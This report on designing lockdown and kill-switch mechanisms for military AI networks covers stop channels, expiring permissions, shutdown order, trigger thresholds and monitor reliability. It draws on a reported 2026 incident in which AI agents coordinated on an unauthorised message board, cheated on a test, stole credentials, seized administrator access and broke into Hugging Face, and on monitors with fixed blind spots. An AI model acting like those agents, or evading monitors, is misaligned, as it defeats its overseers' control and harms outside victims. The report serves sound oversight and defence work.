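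Planners can look for such problems on a dependency map. They add the stop channel to the map, erase every AI system, and check whether a path still runs from the officer to each stop point. Where a path is broken, the channel needs another route, such as a separate radio net, a telephone list or somebody with a key to the server room. Planners have to repeat this check whenever a vendor adds AI to an ordinary product, such as the software that manages the network.

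The agent should have no part in the stop channel, because capable agents may act against a stop. Perez argues that the mechanisms that verify who sent a command and carry it out should work independently of the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order applies to it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the order.

Training a model to obey stop commands is a weak substitute for outside controls, because later training can undo it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) removes the enforcement controls inside the model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive. A military that fine-tunes a commercial model for its own work might remove a safeguard by accident. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial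 use, but this helps little unless the organisation running the model cooperates, as a military presumably would when locking down its own network.

The channel that carries the stop order also has to carry replies from the units. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a headquarters that sends a stop order and hears nothing back might resort to something cruder, such as cutting the power, even if the systems are already shutting down safely. Units should therefore report when they receive the order, and again when they have reached a safe state.

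### Broadcast orders and expiring permissions

A broadcast stop order goes out to every unit at once, and every unit that receives it halts. It works quickly, and nothing stops until somebody sends it, but a unit that is out of contact keeps running. Expiring permission deals with those units by making each unit go to its safe state unless headquarters renews its permission in time.

Railways used the same principle in the nineteenth century. Staff warned of an obstruction by clipping detonators (small explosive charges) to the rail, and a driver who ran over one had to stop. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required drivers to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

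Suppose permission lasts 60 minutes, headquarters renews it every 10, and a unit takes 5 minutes to reach its safe state. Headquarters orders a lockdown and stops all renewals, but one unit loses its link at that moment. The unit has between 50 and 60 minutes of permission left, depending on how recently it received a renewal, so it reaches its safe state 55 to 65 minutes after the order. In general, if permission lasts L minutes, renewals come every R minutes and reaching a safe state takes S minutes, the delay is between L − R + S and L + S minutes.

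The same settings also halt healthy units when communications fail. An outage longer than 60 minutes stops every unit it affects. An outage shorter than 50 minutes stops none, provided that the units can renew as soon as the link returns. If renewals are spread evenly over time, a 55-minute outage stops about half of the affected units. Each of these halts is a small false trip, meaning a lockdown when there is no emergency.

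The choice of settings is a trade-off between these two kinds of failure. The table keeps the 5 minutes for reaching a safe state.

| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Cut-off unit is safe after | Healthy units all halt in an outage longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15–20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 55–65 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 10 minutes | 235–245 minutes | 240 minutes |

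The units on a network do not all need the same setting. A server in a data centre with two separate cables could use the shortest of these settings, while a submarine drone that surfaces twice a day could not use any of them.

A broadcast and an expiring permission work better together than either does alone. If headquarters can reach 950 of 1,000 units, the broadcast brings those 950 to a safe state in a little over 5 minutes. Because permission expires after 60 minutes, the other 50 reach a safe state within 65 minutes, or sooner if they lost contact before the order. Without the expiry, they would run until the link came back or the fuel ran out.

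Expiring permission has drawbacks. The service that issues renewals must have a backup, because if it failed for more than an hour the whole network would halt. An enemy can cause the same halt by jamming the link. Each unit also needs a clock and a permission check that its AI system can't alter. And somebody must be able to stop the renewals. If a program issues them automatically and nobody has the authority to interrupt it, permission never expires for any unit still in contact.

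Engineers have proposed building the check into the processors. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic. They put controls built into the hardware in their lowest class of readiness, for measures that lack working prototypes, and data-centre controls, such as kill switches for the chips, in their highest. Expiring permission will therefore probably have to run as ordinary software outside the model for the next few years.

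### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers must also specify how a unit stops when it receives a stop order or its permission runs out. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts at once, so the machine coasts or drops. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so that a robot arm, for instance, can keep holding a load. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might move again.

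The standard is for machinery, but its categories carry over fairly well to AI systems. Category 0 suits a chat assistant, because stopping it abruptly causes no physical damage. An agent that is updating a database needs category 1, so that it can finish or reverse the change in progress before administrators withdraw its credentials. A small quadcopter could use any of the three. Category 0 makes it fall, category 1 lands it before cutting the motors, and category 2 leaves it hovering. It can hover only until the battery runs down, so a plan that uses category 2 has to set a time limit and name someone to land the aircraft.

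A shutdown order should specify in advance what happens to systems already in operation. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Without a similar provision, an order to stop all AI would leave drone crews to guess whether to land their aircraft or let them fall.

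### The order of the steps

Shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order can be worse than not shutting it down. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so stopping it abruptly may cause the explosion or leak that the operators were trying to avoid. Engineers therefore plan the sequence in advance, and trained operators and automatic systems follow it. In a common design, the plant moves towards its safe state if it loses power or signal, much as a drone would if its permission lapsed.

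Halting one military system may endanger others that are still running. If the software that keeps drones apart stops before the drones do, they may collide. Railways have a similar problem, because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. Under the 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one sooner, laying detonators to warn the next train. Crews later got a wire to clip across the rails, which makes the signalling system treat that section of track as occupied and turn the signals protecting it to danger.

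Switching off a component that seems no longer needed can also undo a stop that has already worked. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

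A lockdown can avoid this if each system keeps running until everything that needs it to reach a safe state has done so. This is a narrower group than the system's dependents, many of which can stop safely without it. Take a small map with two branches:

Model server → route planner → drones

Model server → supply agent → stores database

The drones take 12 minutes to land and need the route planner to find a clear place. The supply agent takes 2 minutes to finish or reverse its open transactions, and it needs the model server to do this. The planner and the server each take 1 minute to save their logs and stop.

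| Minute | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff block new tasks; the drones begin to land and the supply agent begins to close its transactions |
| 2 | The agent has finished, and staff withdraw its credentials |
| 12 | The last drone is down, and the planner begins to save its logs |
| 13 | The planner stops, and the model server begins to save its logs |
| 14 | The model server stops |

The two branches shut down at the same time, so the whole shutdown takes 14 minutes, the length of the longest chain (12 + 1 + 1). Doing one step at a time would take 16 minutes. If staff shut down the server first, it would be off after a minute, but the agent would leave transactions half finished and the planner might fail while the drones were still in the air.

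Fourteen minutes is a long time if the fault is in the model server, because a commander would have to choose between leaving the faulty server running and losing the drones. Engineers can mostly avoid that choice by making the safe states independent of AI. Suppose the drones carry a simple landing routine and the database can reverse unfinished transactions by itself. Staff can then withdraw the agent's credentials and stop the planner and the server together, so that all the AI is off after about a minute. The drones still take 12 minutes to land, but they do so on ordinary software. The same remedy works when two systems each need the other running in order to stop safely, since no shutdown sequence is right for such a pair until one of them has an independent safe state.

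Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act names four measures: stopping a model from producing output, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting the system down. The Act does not say in what order to take them, but it would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating data when they stop it.

### Levels and second signatures

A lockdown can be partial. The Pentagon already has graded levels for defending its networks, called cyber protection conditions, which run from 5 (very low risk) to 1 (very high risk). At levels 5 and 4, the priority is to protect all functions. At level 3 it narrows to critical, essential and support functions, at level 2 to critical and essential functions, and at level 1 to critical functions alone.

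These conditions set priorities for defence rather than switch off AI, but a lockdown could use similar levels. At the first level, units might accept no new AI systems or tasks. At the next, agents might lose permission to change anything. At the third, all AI systems would stop except those on a named list, and at the last, those would stop too. Headquarters could then send just the number of the level, and each unit would already have worked out what to do. A partial step also does less harm if it proves to be a mistake, so an officer may be willing to take it sooner. The Pentagon's labels would need care, however, because they rank functions by how much the department needs them, and a system that serves a critical function may be the one that has gone wrong.

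Levels can also change how long a permission lasts. In a tense week, headquarters might cut it from 60 minutes to 15, accepting more false trips in return for a faster halt. A unit that lost contact before the change would keep its 60-minute permission.

The case for requiring two people to authorise a stop grows stronger as the stop covers more systems. The US military uses a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, so that nobody has access to one alone. Machine-safety standards instead require that an emergency stop take only a single human action and override every other function, on the assumption that stopping one machine is generally safe. A sensible compromise for AI would let one person halt a single system but require two to halt a whole network.

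On these figures, it is better to require a second signature, provided that enough people can give it. With 20 commanders who can each order a lockdown alone, the yearly chance of a mistaken lockdown is 18 per cent. It would fall to about 2 per cent if a second officer had to confirm each order and caught nine mistakes in ten. However, a lockdown would be delayed whenever the second officer was missing. If each officer is reachable 95 per cent of the time, two particular officers are both reachable only 90 per cent of the time, but at least two out of a group of four are reachable more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That last figure assumes that nothing cuts off several of them together, so the four shouldn't all work in the same building.

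Somebody also needs explicit authority to reduce the use of AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company from safety frameworks, other public documents and regulations. They found a named authority that could expand the use of a model, but none that could contract it. Real companies may have such a person, but the public record doesn't identify one. A military plan with the same gap would identify who could approve a new agent but not who could raise the level.

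### Working practice in trading

Financial trading offers a tested example of a switch that covers many automated systems at once. Since 2018, the European Union's RTS 6 rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. A separate article requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with somebody who does.

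The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders but missed the eighth, where obsolete code came back into use. The servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, later found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem developed. Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which brought the old code back there too and made the problem worse.

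Knight would have done better to stop first and look for the cause afterwards. Even a perfect kill function wouldn't have prevented all of the loss, because it cancels only unexecuted orders, and Knight lost its money on shares it had already traded. But the loss averaged about $9 million a minute, so if it had grown evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $45 million.

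A defence network is harder to stop than a trading firm. A firm's orders leave through a limited number of gateways in standard formats, and cancelling an order is nearly always safe. Military AI systems have no common gateway, and many need their own safe state.

OpenAI has adopted a version of the stop-first rule. According to Axios, the company overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident. When monitoring software alerts staff to an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, they are supposed to pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". At Knight, 30 minutes would have been two-thirds of the incident, so the right limit depends on how fast a system can do harm.

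Building a faster switch doesn't help much if most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. Carlucci and colleagues consider cases where the command to kill an AI system arrives after the harm is done. They trace the delay to causes such as a slow decision procedure or a warning that waits in a queue. Suppose a warning takes 10 minutes to reach the right officer, approval takes 20 and the halt itself takes 1. Halving the halt time saves 30 seconds out of 31 minutes. Approving the response beforehand, for events that the plan defines, saves 20 minutes.

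### Dependencies that prevent a shutdown

A network with working switches, a tested shutdown sequence and officers ready to sign may still be impossible to shut down because something vital has come to rely on it. Systems-safety analysis, which studies how accidents arise from interactions between a system's parts, can turn this problem into a design requirement. Analysts describe a hazard, a state that could lead to serious loss, and then write its opposite as a constraint. In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, one hazard is that a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities, so the safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. If that constraint is broken, a second one requires the organisation to detect the mismatch and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

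For a lockdown, the hazard is that nobody can stop an AI system without unacceptable harm. Deployment must therefore never create dependencies that prevent shutdown. If one appears anyway, the military must detect it and either provide a manual or simpler automated fallback, or reduce the system's role until a fallback exists.

Almost any useful AI system creates some dependence, so this requirement can't forbid all dependence. A supply office can survive a shutdown that slows its work for a week. But if an air-defence crew can no longer track missiles without an AI system, a commander is unlikely to switch it off during an attack, however good the switch is. An approving officer could apply the requirement by having the unit stop the system for a day before full deployment and checking that the unit can still do the minimum its mission needs.

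One trial isn't enough, because dependence tends to grow in small steps. Carlucci and colleagues describe how, without anyone making a bad decision, permission exceptions can accumulate at an AI company and the amount of AI-written code can grow while reviewers' time stays fixed. A military unit could become dependent in the same gradual way. It might pass the trial in January because three of its analysts remember how to search imagery by eye, then fail it in December because they have all been posted elsewhere.

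## What should set it off?

Somebody still has to decide when to start a lockdown. A trigger is the signal or finding that justifies one. A trigger that is too sensitive causes false trips, while one that requires too much evidence causes missed trips, meaning emergencies in which the lockdown comes too late or not at all.

Nuclear planners call this conflict the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Locks, codes and second signatures make an unauthorised launch less likely, but any of them may also fail or cause delay when the order is real. A lockdown switch involves the same conflict, but a network can recover from most false lockdowns, whereas a nuclear strike cannot be undone. A military can therefore tolerate some false lockdowns, and how many depends on how much harm a lockdown does and how much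 it prevents.

### What each trigger proves

A failed integrity check is the clearest sign of a compromised model or update. Engineers compute a short code, called a hash, from the approved file, and the code changes if anybody alters the file. A mismatch proves that the file is different, but not that an enemy changed it or that the altered file has run. A contractor, for example, may have installed an update without recording it. In its technical report on its July 2026 incident, OpenAI said that agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in the company's package store with their own version, but that it had found no evidence that any other system then used it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because a fault that entered during training is also in the approved file.

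A single agent that breaks its orders may just have an impossible task or a badly written instruction. If several do so at once, they are much more likely to share a cause. Suppose a network has ten agents, and each misbehaves on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others. Three or more would misbehave on the same day only about once in 24 years, so coincidence would be a poor explanation. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

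Corrupted data is a different kind of problem because the models may be working as designed. If a sensor feed shows ships in the wrong place, staff should cut the feed and pause whatever uses it. Stopping the other AI systems achieves nothing. But if engineers have already used the data to retrain a model, the fault is in the model as well, and cutting the feed won't fix it.

When monitoring fails, nobody would see the AI systems misbehave, though the failure doesn't prove that they are misbehaving. Most such failures are ordinary faults, but intruders have good reason to disable monitoring. OpenAI's agents gained some of the means to do so on 19 July, when they read 956 secrets from one of the company's stores, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. An ordinary breakdown can also be the first sign of something worse. When OpenAI's package store stopped responding on 4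 July, the staff who restored it found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. A sensible plan might therefore be to block new tasks as soon as monitoring fails, and stop the systems if monitoring has not returned within a few minutes.

An outside warning, such as one from an ally, a vendor or a victim, may be accurate but not identify the system at fault. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's servers, but the company didn't know which model had driven it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An enemy can also send a fake warning to provoke a shutdown.

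None of these triggers should require evidence of hostile intent. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test. The agents still stole working credentials, and responders who waited to learn the motive would have lost time for no benefit.

### When a lockdown is worth its cost

Suppose a lockdown causes a loss of C whether or not the emergency is real, and prevents a loss of D if it is. Let p be the probability that it is real. The expected loss is p × D if the systems stay on and C if they are locked down, so a lockdown is better when p is greater than C/D. If C is 10 and D is 200, the commander should order it at any probability above 5 per cent.

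Most lockdowns would prevent only part of the damage, because some of it would happen before the lockdown. If e is the share of the damage that a lockdown can still prevent, the expected loss with a lockdown is C + p × (1 − e) × D, and the threshold rises to C/(e × D). With half of the damage still preventable, the commander in the example needs a probability above 10 per cent. If C is greater than e × D, the threshold is above 100 per cent, and no amount of evidence would justify a lockdown.

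Waiting for better evidence can therefore mean that a stop is no longer worth ordering, even if an emergency now looks more likely. Suppose the commander thinks at the first alarm that an emergency is 6 per cent likely, and the whole loss is still preventable. That is above the 5 per cent threshold, so a stop is worth ordering. Half an hour later, better evidence has raised the probability to 8 per cent, but half of the damage has happened and the threshold is now 10 per cent, so a stop is no longer worth ordering.

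The formula is hard to apply because C and D may both include lives and lost battles. Planners can avoid putting a value on these by asking how many false lockdowns they would accept to stop one real emergency. A threshold of 5 per cent means accepting 19 false lockdowns. The answer will change with the situation, because stopping the same network does far more harm during a missile attack than on a quiet night. Headquarters should work out the figures for a few typical situations beforehand, when there is time to debate them.

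### One system or all of them

Staff can use the same rule to decide which systems to stop. Suppose that stopping any one system does 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 units if intruders have compromised it, so the threshold is again 5 per cent. Staff find that an intruder has taken over one system with a stolen credential. Of the network's 100 other systems, 30 accept the same credential and each has a 40 per cent chance of being compromised. Each of the remaining 70 has a half per cent chance. Staff should stop the 30 and leave the 70 running.

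If nobody knows which 30 systems share the credential, each of the 100 has an average chance of about 12 per cent of being compromised, and the rule favours stopping them all. Seventy healthy systems are then stopped only because there is no list of which systems share the credential. In practice, stopping those 70 would probably do more than 70 times the harm of stopping one, because the people who take over from one system can't also take over from every other.

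Stopping one system is enough if its fault comes from something it doesn't share, such as its own configuration or sensor, and if it couldn't write to anything that other systems read. A shared model, credential, data feed or storage area is a reason to stop everything that uses it. OpenAI's research systems shared several of these. Many used a single credential for the package store. Agents first used this credential to leave each other messages, and later exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access.

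OpenAI eventually stopped the whole family of models behind the incident. By 23 July its staff had reported that every workload using the family was shut down, and on 25 July the company also stopped all training and use of models derived from the main one. On 29 July staff found and shut down another, little-used version. A military that orders a stop by model family should expect to find some versions still running after the shutdown is reported complete.

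Stopping a model doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier activity in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. Staff who had stopped only the original model would have missed this. If agents could write to a shared store, there is a strong case for stopping everything connected to it until somebody has cleaned it.

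### How often an alarm is real

The probability in the decision rule is usually much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests, because real emergencies are rare. For example, a network might have one emergency per 1,000 days and a detector that catches 99 per cent of emergencies but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 emergencies and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. Locking down at every alarm would then be worthwhile only if D is more than about 11 times C, or 22 times C if a lockdown prevents half of the loss.

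Adding detectors helps a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose the network has three detectors and acts only when at least two agree. The chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, since at least two detectors must be wrong on the same day. The chance of catching an emergency rises slightly, to 99.97 per cent, because the network still acts if one detector misses it. About 77 per cent of the alarms are then real, and D needs to be only 1.3 times C.

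A fault that the detectors share, such as a corrupted feed or a faulty update, can remove most of this gain. In the table below, each detector still raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days, but some of those alarms have a common cause that sets off all three together.

| Share of each detector's false alarms with a common cause | False alarms from the group | Alarms that are real | Lockdown worthwhile if D exceeds |
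|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in about 9 years | 77% | 1.3 × C |
| One tenth | One in about 2 years | 45% | 2.2 × C |
| Half | About 2 a year | 16% | 6 × C |
| All | 3 or 4 a year | 9% | 11 × C |

If the three detectors always fail together, they are no better than one. If a common cause is behind even a tenth of the false alarms, the share of alarms that are real falls from 77 to 45 per cent, so making the third detector different from the others may matter more than making it accurate. Detectors can also become less independent after they enter service. Carlucci and colleagues found that routine variation in how people work can gradually erode the independence of an AI company's safeguards. In a military network, this might happen when a contractor moves two detectors onto the same server to save money.

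A false alarm at the North American air-defence command on 9 November 1979 shows the value of a separate source. The command's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. A second screen connected to the same computer would not have exposed the error. Officers concluded that the alarm was false after checking directly with the radar and satellite sensors, which had detected nothing.

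Real AI monitors fall far short of a 99 per cent detection rate. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught only eight of them every time and missed half in all ten trials. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, the chance of missing a given attack ten times would have been about one in 1,000. The monitor evidently had fixed blind spots, which three copies of it would share. The simulated attacks may have been harder to catch than the average real fault, since their designers presumably meant them to be difficult. Even so, if a detector caught half of all emergencies and kept the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, less than 5 per cent of its alarms would be real.

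### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The incident at OpenAI provides an unusually detailed record of how long it can take to get from the first sign of trouble to a stop. The times below are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's technical report, but the time of the intruders' last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

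| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents control the package store and take it offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
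| 13 July, 14:14 | The intruders' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity around the package store |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its detection software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, linked several signals and flagged the break-in. The agents had spread through the company's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

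Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The team that saw the message board in May had the right information, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

The decision of 27 June is the most useful one to compare with the rule. The alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program looks for open connections on other machines. That may well have looked routine during a test of hacking skills, so the staff on call had some reason to think an emergency was unlikely. But pausing a test does little harm. If an escape would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, a probability of escape above 0.1 per cent is enough to justify pausing. That ratio is invented, and the decision is easier to criticise with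 hindsight, but the staff seem to have needed a better reason to stop the test than to let it run.

OpenAI took almost nine days from the first command on a Hugging Face server to identify its agents as the source of the attack, and it did so partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them.

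OpenAI began stopping the tests the day before, without waiting for this attribution. But the first stops came at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. Pausing the tests half an hour after the alert would have prevented all three.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

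According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause an activity if they cannot dismiss an alert about it within 30 minutes, but only for the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so up to an hour may pass before anything stops. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters. Stopping them within an hour would have been soon enough, provided that the monitors had recognised the first steps.

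The monitoring rule covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more powerful model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A data centre can provide that extra capacity more easily than a ship or vehicle can.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested the monitors itself, on past activity, after tuning them with hindsight to catch that type of behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their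 analysis focuses on how the agents worked together.

OpenAI's announcement also gives no false-alarm rate, and without one, nobody can work out how often an alert would be real. An earlier alert would not have guaranteed an earlier stop, as 27 June showed. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's goals accurately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

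### Automatic, human-confirmed or default-to-stop

OpenAI's rule is a default-to-stop trigger, in which an alarm leads to a stop unless somebody shows in time that it is false. An automatic trigger stops the systems as soon as the alarm sounds, while a human-confirmed trigger leaves them running until somebody shows that the alarm is real. The choice matters most when the staff can't tell before the deadline whether the alarm is real.

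The single detector from the earlier example produces about eleven alarms per 1,000 days, one real and ten false. Suppose staff can identify 80 per cent of real alarms and 80 per cent of false ones within 30 minutes, and a real emergency does a fifth of its damage in that time.

| Trigger | False lockdowns in 1,000 days | Expected cost in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 10 | 11C |
| Human-confirmed | 0 | 0.8C + 0.36D |
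| Default-to-stop | 2 | 3C + 0.2D |

The automatic trigger prevents the whole loss but causes eleven lockdowns. Default-to-stop causes three lockdowns and always loses the first fifth of D. Human confirmation avoids false lockdowns, but staff can't confirm one real emergency in five, and all of D is then lost. On these figures, human confirmation gives the lowest total loss if D is less than about 14 times C. Default-to-stop is best from there up to 40 times C, and the automatic trigger is best above that.

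The best choice may therefore differ between parts of one network. Blocking new tasks disrupts little, so software could do it at every alarm. Halting office agents might be the default after 30 minutes. For air defence, where stopping during an attack could do as much harm as the fault, a commander would probably want confirmation first.

A default also has to work when nobody responds to an alert. Under OpenAI's current rule, a person still has to pause the activity, so it continues if nobody responds. The company is building software to end tests automatically if alerted staff don't respond within a short time. A military version would need the same feature, since the people on call may be asleep, under attack or cut off.

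Thirty minutes is enough to rule out many false alarms but rarely enough to find the cause. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours even with AI doing the analysis. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents recommends that staff be able to take at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. Under a lockdown plan, the officer on duty should likewise have to decide only whether the alarm is clearly false.

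Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would match the response to the type of emergency. If control is lost by accident, for instance because several systems interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, since breaking the link between the systems ends the trouble. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, each authorised by a person, because the system will adapt to whatever the defenders do.

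Responders may not know which kind they are facing. OpenAI's agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which fits Gruetzemacher's description of an accident, but they also worked around the controls staff put in their way. He accepts that the two kinds can overlap, and he leaves detection and verification out of his framework. The safest course is probably to let the automatic breaker act first, at a level that does little harm, and to decide on further measures while it is in effect.

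### Thresholds announced in advance

Stock exchanges have used automatic circuit breakers for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The exceptions are also set in advance. In the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day, only the 20 per cent threshold applies. When the 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was bad enough to stop trading.

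The short halt is as useful as the fixed number because, like a partial lockdown, it disrupts less than a full shutdown and so needs less evidence to justify it. A defence network could set a threshold for each level of lockdown, with the lowest triggering only a brief pause.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes circuit breakers for military AI, to stop opposing sides' systems from driving each other into a war that neither side intended. It illustrates the danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The market-wide breakers then in place did not prevent the crash, and exchanges later added breakers for individual shares.

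The military version would track an "escalation metric", built from measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric passed a set level, autonomous weapons and decision systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could still follow events. No fault detector could provide this trigger, because the fighting could escalate while every system was working as designed.

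The proposal would depend on a treaty, since a circuit breaker on only one side would leave the other free to continue. The paper also concedes that combat has no equivalent of the stock exchange, which can halt every trader at once, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold. It suggests designing the metric to detect subtler aggression, and accepts that defenders might suffer some short-term defeats in return for avoiding a wider war, though a commander who expected to be defeated might not accept this.

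A defence force can lock down its own network without a treaty, and headquarters can tell its units the thresholds without publishing them. But it has no single number, like a share index, to use as a trigger. The nearest substitute may be the number of unrelated systems with a confirmed fault. One faulty system would justify isolating it and whatever shares its model or credentials. At two, all agents would halt, and at three, everything outside the list of exceptions would stop. Systems should count as unrelated only if they share no model, credential or data feed, and if different detectors found their faults. Otherwise one bad sensor feed could produce three apparent faults and shut down the network.

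## What happened when the Pentagon removed one company's AI?

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 is the closest real case to a lockdown, though conditions were easier than they would be in an emergency. Officials announced the removal months ahead, it covered only one vendor, units could keep using Claude while they prepared, and rival companies were willing to supply replacements. It still took about seven months, during which US forces used Claude in a war with Iran.

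### Two contract limits and two lawsuits

Claude was hard to give up because it had no competitor on the classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract for its most advanced models, and made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. In February 2026, according to Defense One (2026), Claude was still the only model from these four companies running on classified networks. A defence official said this was partly because Anthropic's tools had been the easiest to deploy.

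Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It argued that existing rules already prohibited both uses, and that a vendor who restricted lawful uses would be inserting itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

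On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. He allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

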